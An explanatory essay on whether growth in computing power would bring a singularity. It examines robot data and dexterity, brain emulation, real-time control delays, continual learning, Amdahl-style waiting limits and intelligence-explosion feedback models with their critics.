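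Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs of reading. Waymo's 447,000 hours equal only 51 years of non-stop driving, far short of 100,000, but they were enough to train useful models for that one task. Collection has also sped up. In November 2025 Generalist AI, an American start-up, claimed to have 270,000 hours of data on handling real objects, or about 31 years, and to be adding 10,000 hours a week. If that is right, one company had about 30 times as much data as the largest collection Goldberg had reported three months earlier. Even so, at that rate it would take almost 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

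Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers can combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics, which they can test one part at a time. The resulting robots may be reliable enough to sell for a narrow job, and they then collect data while earning money. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data. The company then used what it had learned to move from sorting to stacking. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but it does explain who would pay for a million robots.

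### Simulation and video

Simulation could avoid the need for so many robots. A data centre running 10,000 simulated robots, each at ten times normal speed, would produce 876 million simulated hours in a year. Goldberg accepts that this works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on tiny changes in friction and shape where the fingers touch the object. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

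When OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube in 2019, computing power replaced real practice, but the resulting skill was narrow and unreliable. The company trained the hand entirely in simulation, randomly varying properties such as friction and the size of the cube so that the program would learn to cope with real conditions. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The real hand then solved the cube in about 60 per cent of attempts when lightly scrambled and 20 per cent when fully scrambled. Another program worked out which faces to turn, so all that practice went into the movements of one hand with one object.

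The other reply to Goldberg is that robots can learn by watching people. The robot maker Figure plans to train its humanoids on video of everyday activities, and Tesla has workers wear cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Waymo's study gives this reply some support. Waymo trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations. But all the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles, which measure distance and speed directly. A car's path also shows most of what its driver did, while a hand's path doesn't show how tightly it is gripping a fragile object such as an egg.

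### Dexterity and touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks thinks it is a mistake to try to teach humanoid robots dexterity without data on touch. He points to three great successes of learning from raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers already had a way to record the signal so that people elsewhere could understand it. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, photographs keep what the eye needs, and writing carries language without the speaker. The recordings therefore contained what a learning program had to learn. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so there is no archive to train on, and engineers don't yet know what one would have to contain.

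A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Other sensors measure how far muscles stretch and how hard they pull. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden that show how much touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes four times as long.

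Remote operation doesn't capture much of this either. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that operators feel no force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and place things only to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, which may be why so many demonstrations feature them. Holson suggests harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

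A good answer to Brooks comes from his own *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), which points out that a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber, with two fingers and no sense of touch at their tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. If so, much of what robots lack is control, which they might learn without thousands of touch sensors. Surgeons who used the da Vinci surgical robot worked for more than twenty years with almost no sense of force, and sewed tissue mainly by sight. Even the woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match. But all of these people had learned to use their hands with a full sense of touch, so the examples show that someone can use a skill without much touch, not that a machine can learn it that way.

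Engineers can also start recording touch. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fixes a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the operator's own. The robot hand copies the operator's finger movements while its sensors record what it touches. The shortage of touch data therefore looks solvable, but engineers would have to collect the data almost from scratch, and faster processors wouldn't remove that work.

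Brooks objects to the timetable and the method, since in 2008 he saw no reason why dexterous humanoids shouldn't exist by the middle of the century. He now expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", while investors put billions of dollars into it. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for some of that money.

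### Driverless cars and humanoid robots in late 2026

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in parts of several American cities. Waymo says it gave about 15 million rides in 2025. The cars still depend on people who advise them remotely in unfamiliar situations. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, which faster computers in the cars would not have cleared. Some cars stopped and blocked the road.

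Humanoid robots are much less capable. Figure says that its robots worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW factory in South Carolina in 2025, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. The work is useful but repetitive, and the factory controls the setting. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid, and it planned to have staff operate the robot remotely for chores it couldn't yet do. Customers would in effect help pay for its training data. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect humanoids to replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Developers' videos are weak evidence for this, because they seldom show how often a robot fails or how much help it gets.

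Self-driving cars are ahead of household robots mainly because driving is easier to measure and control. A driver steers, accelerates and brakes, and the car should touch nothing except the road. Every trip also produces a record of a person or a program driving. A household robot has to use dozens of joints and touch almost everything it works with, and until recently nobody had a reason to record such work.

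Businesses can make robots' work easier by changing the surroundings. Brooks notes that online shops' soft packaging developed alongside the suction cups that lift it, so warehouses could use robots without waiting for robots that had dexterous fingers. This progress is gradual because somebody has to redesign each product or building.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation is a harder test of the idea that sensors and compute are enough. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to respond as that brain does. It would provide the program for a humanlike mind that Moravec lacked, without anyone having to invent it. The sensors are microscopes and other instruments that measure brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) divides the work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections and running the model.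 Only running the model is mainly a matter of compute.

The computing power to run a model of a human brain might already exist. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model that treats neurons as fairly simple units would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the rated speed of a thousand H100 chips. A model that follows the electrical state of each part of a neuron would need about 10²² FLOP/s, or ten million chips, which would take TSMC several years to make at its 2024 rate.

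The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest evidence that more than computing power is needed. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Any laptop could run a model of that size, but nobody has built one that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly each affects the next. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The map predicted these responses poorly, partly because neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside their direct connections.

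Results from fruit flies are more hopeful. In 2024 a collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple model that treats all neurons alike and bases the strength of each link on the number of contacts between the two neurons. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. So a wiring map can explain some behaviour without much other measurement, at least in circuits that run fairly directly from the senses to the muscles.

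Larger brains are mostly unmapped. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with about half a billion connections. A group of electron microscopes took about six months to image the tissue and produced 1,600 terabytes of data. A human brain has 1.5 million times that volume by Moravec's figure, so the same microscopes would need about 750,000 years to image it and would produce 2.4 billion terabytes. As with Goldberg's robots, more machines would shorten the time. Computing power also helps, because programs trace most of the neurons in the images, but people still have to correct the mistakes. For the fly's brain, those corrections took about 33 person-years.

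Computers can already simulate more of a brain than anyone has measured. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan reported using the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. Fugaku took 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, but missing data was a much bigger problem than speed. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team had to fill in most of the individual connections from averages. Emulating a human brain might take a thousand chips or ten million, depending on which details of real neurons matter, and only more measurements of brains can settle that.

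## Acting and learning in real time

The fifth premise of the singularity argument is that machines will both respond and learn in real time. Fugaku's simulated mouse cortex ran 32 times slower than a real one, too slow for a mouse to escape a predator. People who expect a sudden transition often also assume that machines will finish long projects, such as developing a drug, in a fraction of the time people need. Computing power helps differently with responding, learning and finishing projects. A faster chip can shorten a robot's reaction time without helping it learn, and a robot that reacts and learns quickly still can't make a patient recover sooner.

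### Planning ahead of the delay

A robot controlled 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each step. If its model takes 100 milliseconds to turn a camera picture into a movement, five steps go by before the answer arrives. The model therefore has to plan at least five steps ahead:

delay in steps = computing time ÷ time per step = 100 ÷ 20 = 5.

Real delays can be longer. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a robot model with 7 billion parameters that still took 321 milliseconds, or 16 steps, after its developers optimised it for speed.

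Developers usually deal with the delay by having the model plan movements in batches. The model that Black and colleagues used, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, produces 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. In the simplest arrangement, the robot makes 25 of them, then stops and waits for the next batch. The pauses waste time and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from. The robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next batch while it carries out the current one, but then the two may not fit together. If the old batch takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them could steer it into the obstacle.

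Black and colleagues treated this problem like filling in the missing part of a photograph. If the calculation takes six steps, the robot will make six more movements from the old batch before the new one is ready. The program copies those six into the start of the new batch, and the model fills in the rest to follow smoothly from them. The team compared this method with simpler ones in 480 trials on a two-armed robot, including tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Even with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, the new method completed tasks as quickly as it did without the extra delay. The stop-and-wait robot got slower as the delay grew, and averaging made the robot shake so hard that it triggered its safety stop.

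Planning in batches hides the delay but doesn't remove it. Suppose the robot starts a new calculation every 25 steps and each calculation takes six. If a glass slips just after the camera takes a picture, the robot may not react for 31 steps, or 620 milliseconds, and the glass could fall nearly 1.9 metres in that time. Starting a calculation every six steps cuts the longest wait to 240 milliseconds, in which the glass could fall 28 centimetres.

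The smoothing also lengthened the calculation, from 76 to 97 milliseconds in the original tests, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measured a 79 per cent increase on other hardware. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed this extra time by simulating the delay during training, so that the model learns to continue from movements already under way. With this method, a robot made espresso and built boxes as well and as fast as with the earlier one. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four ways of coping with delays of up to 20 steps, and found simulating the delay during training the most robust of those that rely on training.

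Faster chips help. *DEFLECT* (2026) reports that π0.5 takes 152 milliseconds on one graphics card, 79 on a faster one and 57 on the fastest of the three. At 30 commands a second, the delay falls from five steps on the slowest card to two on the fastest.

### Why larger models can react more slowly

A larger model needs more arithmetic and more parameters fetched from memory for each answer. If developers use extra compute to train a larger model and then run it on the same chip, a robot it controls takes longer to react.

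Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, using models of four sizes that interpret images and language. They ran each model in two ways. In the first, every new batch of movements had to wait for the model. In the second, a smaller network produced the movements from fresh camera images and the model's most recent output.

| Parameters in the large model | Updates a second, waiting for it | Tasks completed | Updates a second, split system | Tasks completed |
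|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 9.7 | 64.5% | 20 | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 | 66.4% | 20 | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 | 63.6% | 20 | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 | 62.7% | 20 | 65.9% |

The loss of speed is clear, but the success rates are less certain. Each rate comes from about 250 simulated trials, so chance would typically shift it by about three percentage points. But the largest model did no better than the smaller ones in either arrangement. On a real humanoid, the split system completed 23 of 24 attempts to pick up and place objects, compared with 16 of 24 for the other arrangement, though the team had also improved how it joined successive batches.

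Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, has the same division between a slow planner and a fast controller. The planner has 7 billion parameters and updates its interpretation of the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. The controller has 80 million parameters and sends 200 commands a second to the upper body, or about 25 for each update from the planner. Figure trained the two parts with a time gap between their inputs, to match the gap they would have on the robot. This kind of training seems to matter, because when Wang and colleagues split their system without it, the robot did no better than one that waited for the large model.

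Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) added a third network, with 10 million parameters, that adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. The robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions, but Figure doesn't say how many attempts it made. Helix 2.5 followed in September. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), it succeeded in 56 per cent of the company's own trials in 30 homes where Figure had collected no data. The robot was allowed up to a minute to put away each toy and three minutes to fold each towel, so rapid joint control evidently doesn't make a robot quick at housework.

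Splitting the system also doesn't speed up the slow part. In the tests in *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the fast part took about 5 milliseconds and the slow part about 319. If someone shouts "not that one", the robot may carry on for about a third of a second before the new instruction affects its movements. The split let the computer running π0.5 produce 19.7 movements a second instead of 8.7, but communication delays still made steady control at 20 a second unreliable.

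Growth in training compute could make the problem worse. If compute grew fivefold a year, the best size for a driving model like Waymo's would grow about 2.8-fold, while AI chips get only 36 per cent faster. If a company followed both trends, its system's response time would roughly double every year unless it split the system or shrank the finished model. Engineers already know how to do both, so response speed looks like the easier half of the fifth premise.

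### Why most models stop learning

Most deployed models don't change their parameters during use. Limited computing power is only part of the reason. A model that learned from everything it read would need roughly three times as much compute, but the world's AI computing power grew by about that much in 2025.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing a released model is that it loses its certification. Test results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to the exact numbers that make up the model, so a model that changes every day would need new checks every day. The paper proposes keeping the changes within limits that preserve the released file, and proves that training cannot exceed them. One of the eight steps in its argument remains open. An unchanged file would solve only part of the problem, because a model that has learned something will behave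 differently from the one the reviewers tested.

Learning can also destroy what a model already does well. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes this "catastrophic forgetting" as new information overwriting earlier capabilities. It can happen even in a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is

a × x + b × y.

Suppose training has set both weights, a and b, to 1, so the model correctly gives 2 when x and y are both 1. It now has to learn to give 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Training on the new example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by zero. When x and y are both 1, the model now gives 4 instead of 2. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would produce the correct output for both examples, but training reaches them only if it also includes the old example, a method researchers call replay. Replay works, but it requires the old data,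 which the people updating the model often don't have.

### Results on forgetting in 2026

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to words that are missing from the new text. When a model learns which word comes next, training lowers the scores of all the others. The score of a word that never appears in the new text therefore only falls, and the usual training procedure turns these small reductions into large ones. Changing one line of that procedure removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test on Korean text, adding replay raised this to about 80 per cent. Repairing the affected parameters afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent.

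Forgetting may also matter less in ordinary updates than in laboratory tests, where the new material often has little in common with the old. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, five of six models trained further on newer text also got better at questions about earlier events, and the quality of the new text mattered more than forgetting did.

These are the most encouraging results of the year, but they come from separate rounds of training on text that someone has collected. A household robot that learned on the job would have to update itself from a few clumsy attempts at opening a particular drawer, and work out which attempts were worth learning from.

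### Long inputs and stored notes

A model can adapt without changing its parameters, because everything in its input affects its answer. If an office worker pastes in three invoices in the company's format, the model can usually write a fourth. Developers extend this by having the model save notes, which a program adds to the input when they seem relevant. With these notes, a model that would otherwise be like Bostrom's recruit, for whom it is always the first day at the job, has at least some record of earlier work.

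The folder is limited by how much text a model can read at once and by what notes can teach. Some models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is what a person hears and reads in 25 days at 30,000 words a day. Processing that much text takes a model with 100 billion parameters at least 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 11 minutes on one H100 at 30 per cent of its rated speed, unless the company has stored the intermediate results. More compute would make longer inputs practical. But nobody learns to ride a bicycle from notes, which work best for things people can put into words, such as a customer's address or the cause of last week's fault.

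### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue that AI has to move beyond learning from human data. The strongest models will soon have little left to learn from such data, they say, and imitating people can't produce discoveries people haven't made. A system that learns from its own actions gets new data for as long as it acts, and the data become more useful as the system improves.

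They want each system to have continuous experience lasting months or years, instead of short conversations that it doesn't remember. They also want its rewards to come from measured results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today's models learn mainly from an expert's opinion of whether the advice sounds good. The user would set the goal and could correct the reward if the assistant started pursuing the wrong thing.

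Silver and Sutton's main evidence is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more, while a formal proof system checked its reasoning. This check is quick and conclusive, whereas a health assistant has to wait until morning to find out how someone slept. Collecting 100 million nights of sleep would take about 274,000 users a year, and the results would still be hard to interpret, because people sleep badly for many reasons. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended real-world problems, but they expect systems that can use computers and reason at length to do so.

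They think computers are already powerful enough but the methods need work, writing that today's technology "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation", given appropriately chosen algorithms. Russell also expects progress to depend on new ideas, though he is much less confident about when they will come. The work on updating models with newer text presents a more optimistic view of existing methods, at least for keeping a model's knowledge current.

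The results so far support the view that the shortage is of methods rather than compute. More compute would allow extra training, longer inputs and separate copies for different users, but it wouldn't give a model a way to judge which experiences to trust. If a thousand customers insist that a faulty product is safe, a model that learns from its conversations needs some way to avoid learning the false claim. The one-line change that reduced forgetting used hardly any extra compute, and anyone could have made it years earlier if they had known what to change.

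### Projects that wait on the world

A machine that thinks very quickly may still have to wait for materials, patients or experiments. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to a project. If a share p of the time goes on waiting for the world and thinking becomes s times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old, is

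(1 − p) ÷ s + p.

Suppose p is 20 per cent. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total time to 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original, so the project runs 3.6 times as fast. Thinking a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking, the 20 per cent remains, so the speedup cannot exceed fivefold.

Chips are a good test because an intelligence explosion might depend on better ones. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), says that a factory needs three months to make a chip and that people hardly affect the time. Hotz, whose company comma sells driver-assistance devices, gives no source for the figure. If he is right, and engineers need nine months to design the chip, p is 25 per cent and the largest possible gain is fourfold. If the first version has a fault and the factory has to make a second, waiting takes six months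 out of 15 and the limit falls to 2.5-fold, although an AI designer that made fewer mistakes might avoid the second round.

Drug trials involve more waiting. Suppose researchers need a year to plan a trial and analyse the results, a year to recruit patients and two years to follow them. Waiting makes up 75 per cent of the time, so infinitely fast thinking would cut four years to three. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so designing it instantly would have saved two days out of nearly a year.

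Someone who expects a much faster transition can reply that p isn't fixed, because intelligence can reduce the waiting as well as the thinking. If better planning makes the waiting r times shorter, the total becomes

(1 − p) ÷ s + p ÷ r.

With p at 20 per cent and infinitely fast thinking, a fourfold cut in waiting raises the limit from fivefold to twentyfold.

Running experiments in parallel and choosing them better can both shorten the wait for an answer. Suppose a chemist has 64 substances, one of which works, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time could take up to 63 weeks. With 64 sets of equipment, she needs only one week. If the substances can be mixed, a better plan lets her find the right one in six weeks without buying more equipment, by testing half of the remaining candidates together each week.

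Moderna tested its Covid-19 vaccine by giving about 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo and waiting for enough of them to catch the disease. With twice as many volunteers, the trial would have reached the same number of infections in about half the time. Manufacturers also made doses before they had the results, so production overlapped with the trial. That is why the vaccine took less than a year, when most earlier ones had taken many. But finding out whether a drug causes harm after two years still takes two years, however many volunteers there are.

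Simulation is the reply that depends most directly on compute. Engineers already test chip designs in software before sending them to a factory, which works because they understand the rules of circuits well. Simulating a patient would require equally reliable rules for the liver, the immune system and other parts of the body, and biologists can find many of those rules only through slow experiments. The fivefold limit is therefore too strict for projects that scientists can simulate or divide among many laboratories, but about right for those that require one long wait that can't be split up.

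Money can shorten some waits without extra intelligence, as in Hotz's comparison of air freight with a three-week sea voyage. AI research involves less physical waiting than most projects because nearly all its experiments run on computers, though researchers may have to wait for enough compute to run them.

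## Whether the combination would bring sudden change

The sixth premise is that faster computers, better AI and more capable robots will speed one another up until change becomes sudden. The simplest argument for it needs only the computers. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that programs as able as those people then take over. After two years, the programs' own computers run twice as fast. The next doubling also needs two years of work, but the programs now do that much work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total time is

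2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This is hyperbolic growth, and the series ends after four years only because every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each doubling needs h times as much work as the one before, and the programs doing it are twice as fast, it takes h ÷ 2 times as long.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
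| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth slows down |

Chip research has become harder. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Assuming one doubling every two years, each took about 14 per cent more work than the last. At that rate, the series would end after about 4.7 years instead of four. Thorstad counts this trend against a singularity, but it is too weak to defeat this argument.

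The bigger problem is that thinking is only part of the work. The fifth doubling would have to take about six weeks, but Hotz says a factory needs twice that long to make a chip.

Even if the series ran its course, it would produce speed, which Hutter distinguishes from intelligence. He imagines simulated people in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up both equally, the people notice only that the real world outside seems to slow down. Some tasks also have a limit on how well anyone can do them. Nobody can do better at noughts and crosses than a player who never makes a mistake, so a faster computer would only make the same moves sooner.

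### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill split the process into three loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help build more chips. An intelligence explosion could run on the first loop alone, on the first two, or on all three.

The software loop is the fastest, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this loop for that reason. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Training a major new model can still take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model in the meantime.

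A better chip design has to be manufactured before anyone benefits, so the second loop takes months at best. The third loop takes years, because a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Only this loop needs robots, or many more builders and technicians. Even if robots could build a second factory and a second set of robots in a year, chip output would double only once a year until better technology shortened the doubling time.

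According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and might fit ten. In a companion piece, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill examine whether each feedback loop would speed up over time. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions.

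### Do converging technologies multiply each other?

Kurzweil expects genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to reinforce one another. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler similarly argue in their 2020 book *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* that technologies growing exponentially have a much larger effect when they converge.

One way to read this is that the improvements multiply. Suppose chips, software, sensors and robots each get 1.5 times better every year, and the usefulness of a machine that combines them is the product of the four. Its usefulness then grows by 1.5⁴, or about fivefold, a year. That is fast, but the rate stays the same every year, because multiplying exponential trends only gives a steeper exponential trend. Multiplication can also make a combined machine less reliable. If a household chore has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one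 95 per cent of the time, it completes the chore only 36 per cent of the time.

Growth accelerates only if progress in one field raises the speed of progress in another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage rise in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities around a loop to find its strength. Suppose that 1 per cent better chips speed up software research by 1.5 per cent, 1 per cent better software speeds up robot development by 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent better robots speed up chip development by 0.2 per cent. The loop's strength is then 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24. If nothing else feeds back, the strength must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating, so the effect of this loop dies away.

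The claim about convergence therefore depends on its weakest links, and the ones involving robots look weak at present. Robots do little of the work of developing chips, and more compute doesn't supply the recordings of touch and force that robots need. The financial feedback loop is more convincing. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which improve the AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within AI companies. It works more slowly than software research because it requires building data centres.

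### Many more researchers with the same computers

If AI takes over AI research, the supply of researchers could grow enormously while the supply of chips hardly changes. Economists use a formula for how much the extra researchers would add:

Y = [0.5Kʳ + 0.5Lʳ]^(1/r).

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and r describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If r is negative, K and L are complements, like bread and an oven. If r is positive, they are substitutes, like gas and electric heating. We can start with K and L at 1, which makes output 1, and then increase only L.

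| r | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When r is negative, Lʳ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/r). This limit is 2 for r = −1, the same ceiling that Amdahl's law gives for a project that spends half its time waiting, and 32 for r = −0.2. Whether unlimited AI labour would double the pace of research or multiply it without limit therefore depends on the value of r, which nobody knows well.

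Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate r from how much more compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. In their first model, a 1 per cent rise in salaries relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. This implies that compute and employees are substitutes, with an r of about 0.6.

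Their second model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Research then depends on how many large experiments a company can run, and the price of each has risen faster than salaries. Under this assumption, the same companies appear to treat experiments and labour as almost perfect complements, so extra researchers without extra experiments would add practically nothing.

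Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of large experiments constant. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Better data might not settle the question, because the answer also depends on how well researchers can predict large models from small ones, and the scaling laws described earlier show that they sometimes can.

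AI labour may also be unable to replace some human labour, however much compute is available. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, leaving experiments aside. It distinguishes greater efficiency, which provides more AI labour for the same compute, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In a simple version of the model, where Amdahl's law applies, cutting that share from 10 to 5 per cent raises the limit on research speed from tenfold to twentyfold, which no gain in efficiency could do.

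Uneven progress within the software has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a training system until the other parts limit further gains. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, the whole system becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving.

### Objections from Walsh and Thorstad

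The computer scientist Toby Walsh set out six objections to runaway growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, although he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. The best known, borrowed from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good objection to the argument about doubling speeds, but it is weaker against the software loop, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same compute, as Chinchilla showed, rather than the same model running faster.

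Walsh also argued that performing a task well is different from being able to improve how one learns. In 2016 he pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that people had made all the advances in their design. AI systems have since begun to improve how models learn, though the gain in one example is small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

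His third objection is that human intelligence is only one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards, so there is no reason for growth to take off at that point. Cunningham and colleagues' test for acceleration is consistent with this, because it depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research, not on whether AI has reached human level.

#### Diminishing returns

Walsh's argument from diminishing returns mirrors the one about doubling speeds. If the first improvement adds 1 to a system's intelligence, the next adds ½ and the one after that ¼, the system can improve forever and never gain more than 2. Thorstad gives evidence that research becomes less productive. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would face the same decline, because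 good ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

The reply is that harder problems don't slow research down if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Chan and colleagues work through an example in which AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as good, the same computers can do twice as much research. Based on past AI research, they estimate that this multiplies the rate of improvement by about 2.6, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by about 0.5. The net effect is 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from 4.5 months, nine doublings take

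4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The factor of 2.6 is suspiciously large. Researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work, so twice as many should achieve at most about twice as much, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their model. The researchers in the data probably did better because they also had more compute every year, and Chan and colleagues warn that this would make their estimate too high. If the factor were 2 and the other factor stayed the same, the two would almost exactly cancel, and progress would continue at a steady pace.

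Progress accelerates if the ratio of the benefit of more researchers to the growing difficulty of research exceeds 1. The underlying estimates cover three areas of AI research, and the ratio's central value in each is between 1.2 and 1.9. But in two of the areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1, so acceleration is possible but not established.

Thorstad is right that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to transistors, but whether its growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. He relies on Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. The 242 points that a program gains from ten times the compute multiply its odds against its earlier version by four. Measured by odds, exponential growth in compute does produce exponential improvement, although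 at a slower rate.

#### Hard limits

Both men also appeal to physical limits, but those limits allow an enormous increase first. Walsh adds a mathematical limit, since the work needed to solve some problems grows faster than any exponential improvement in computers.

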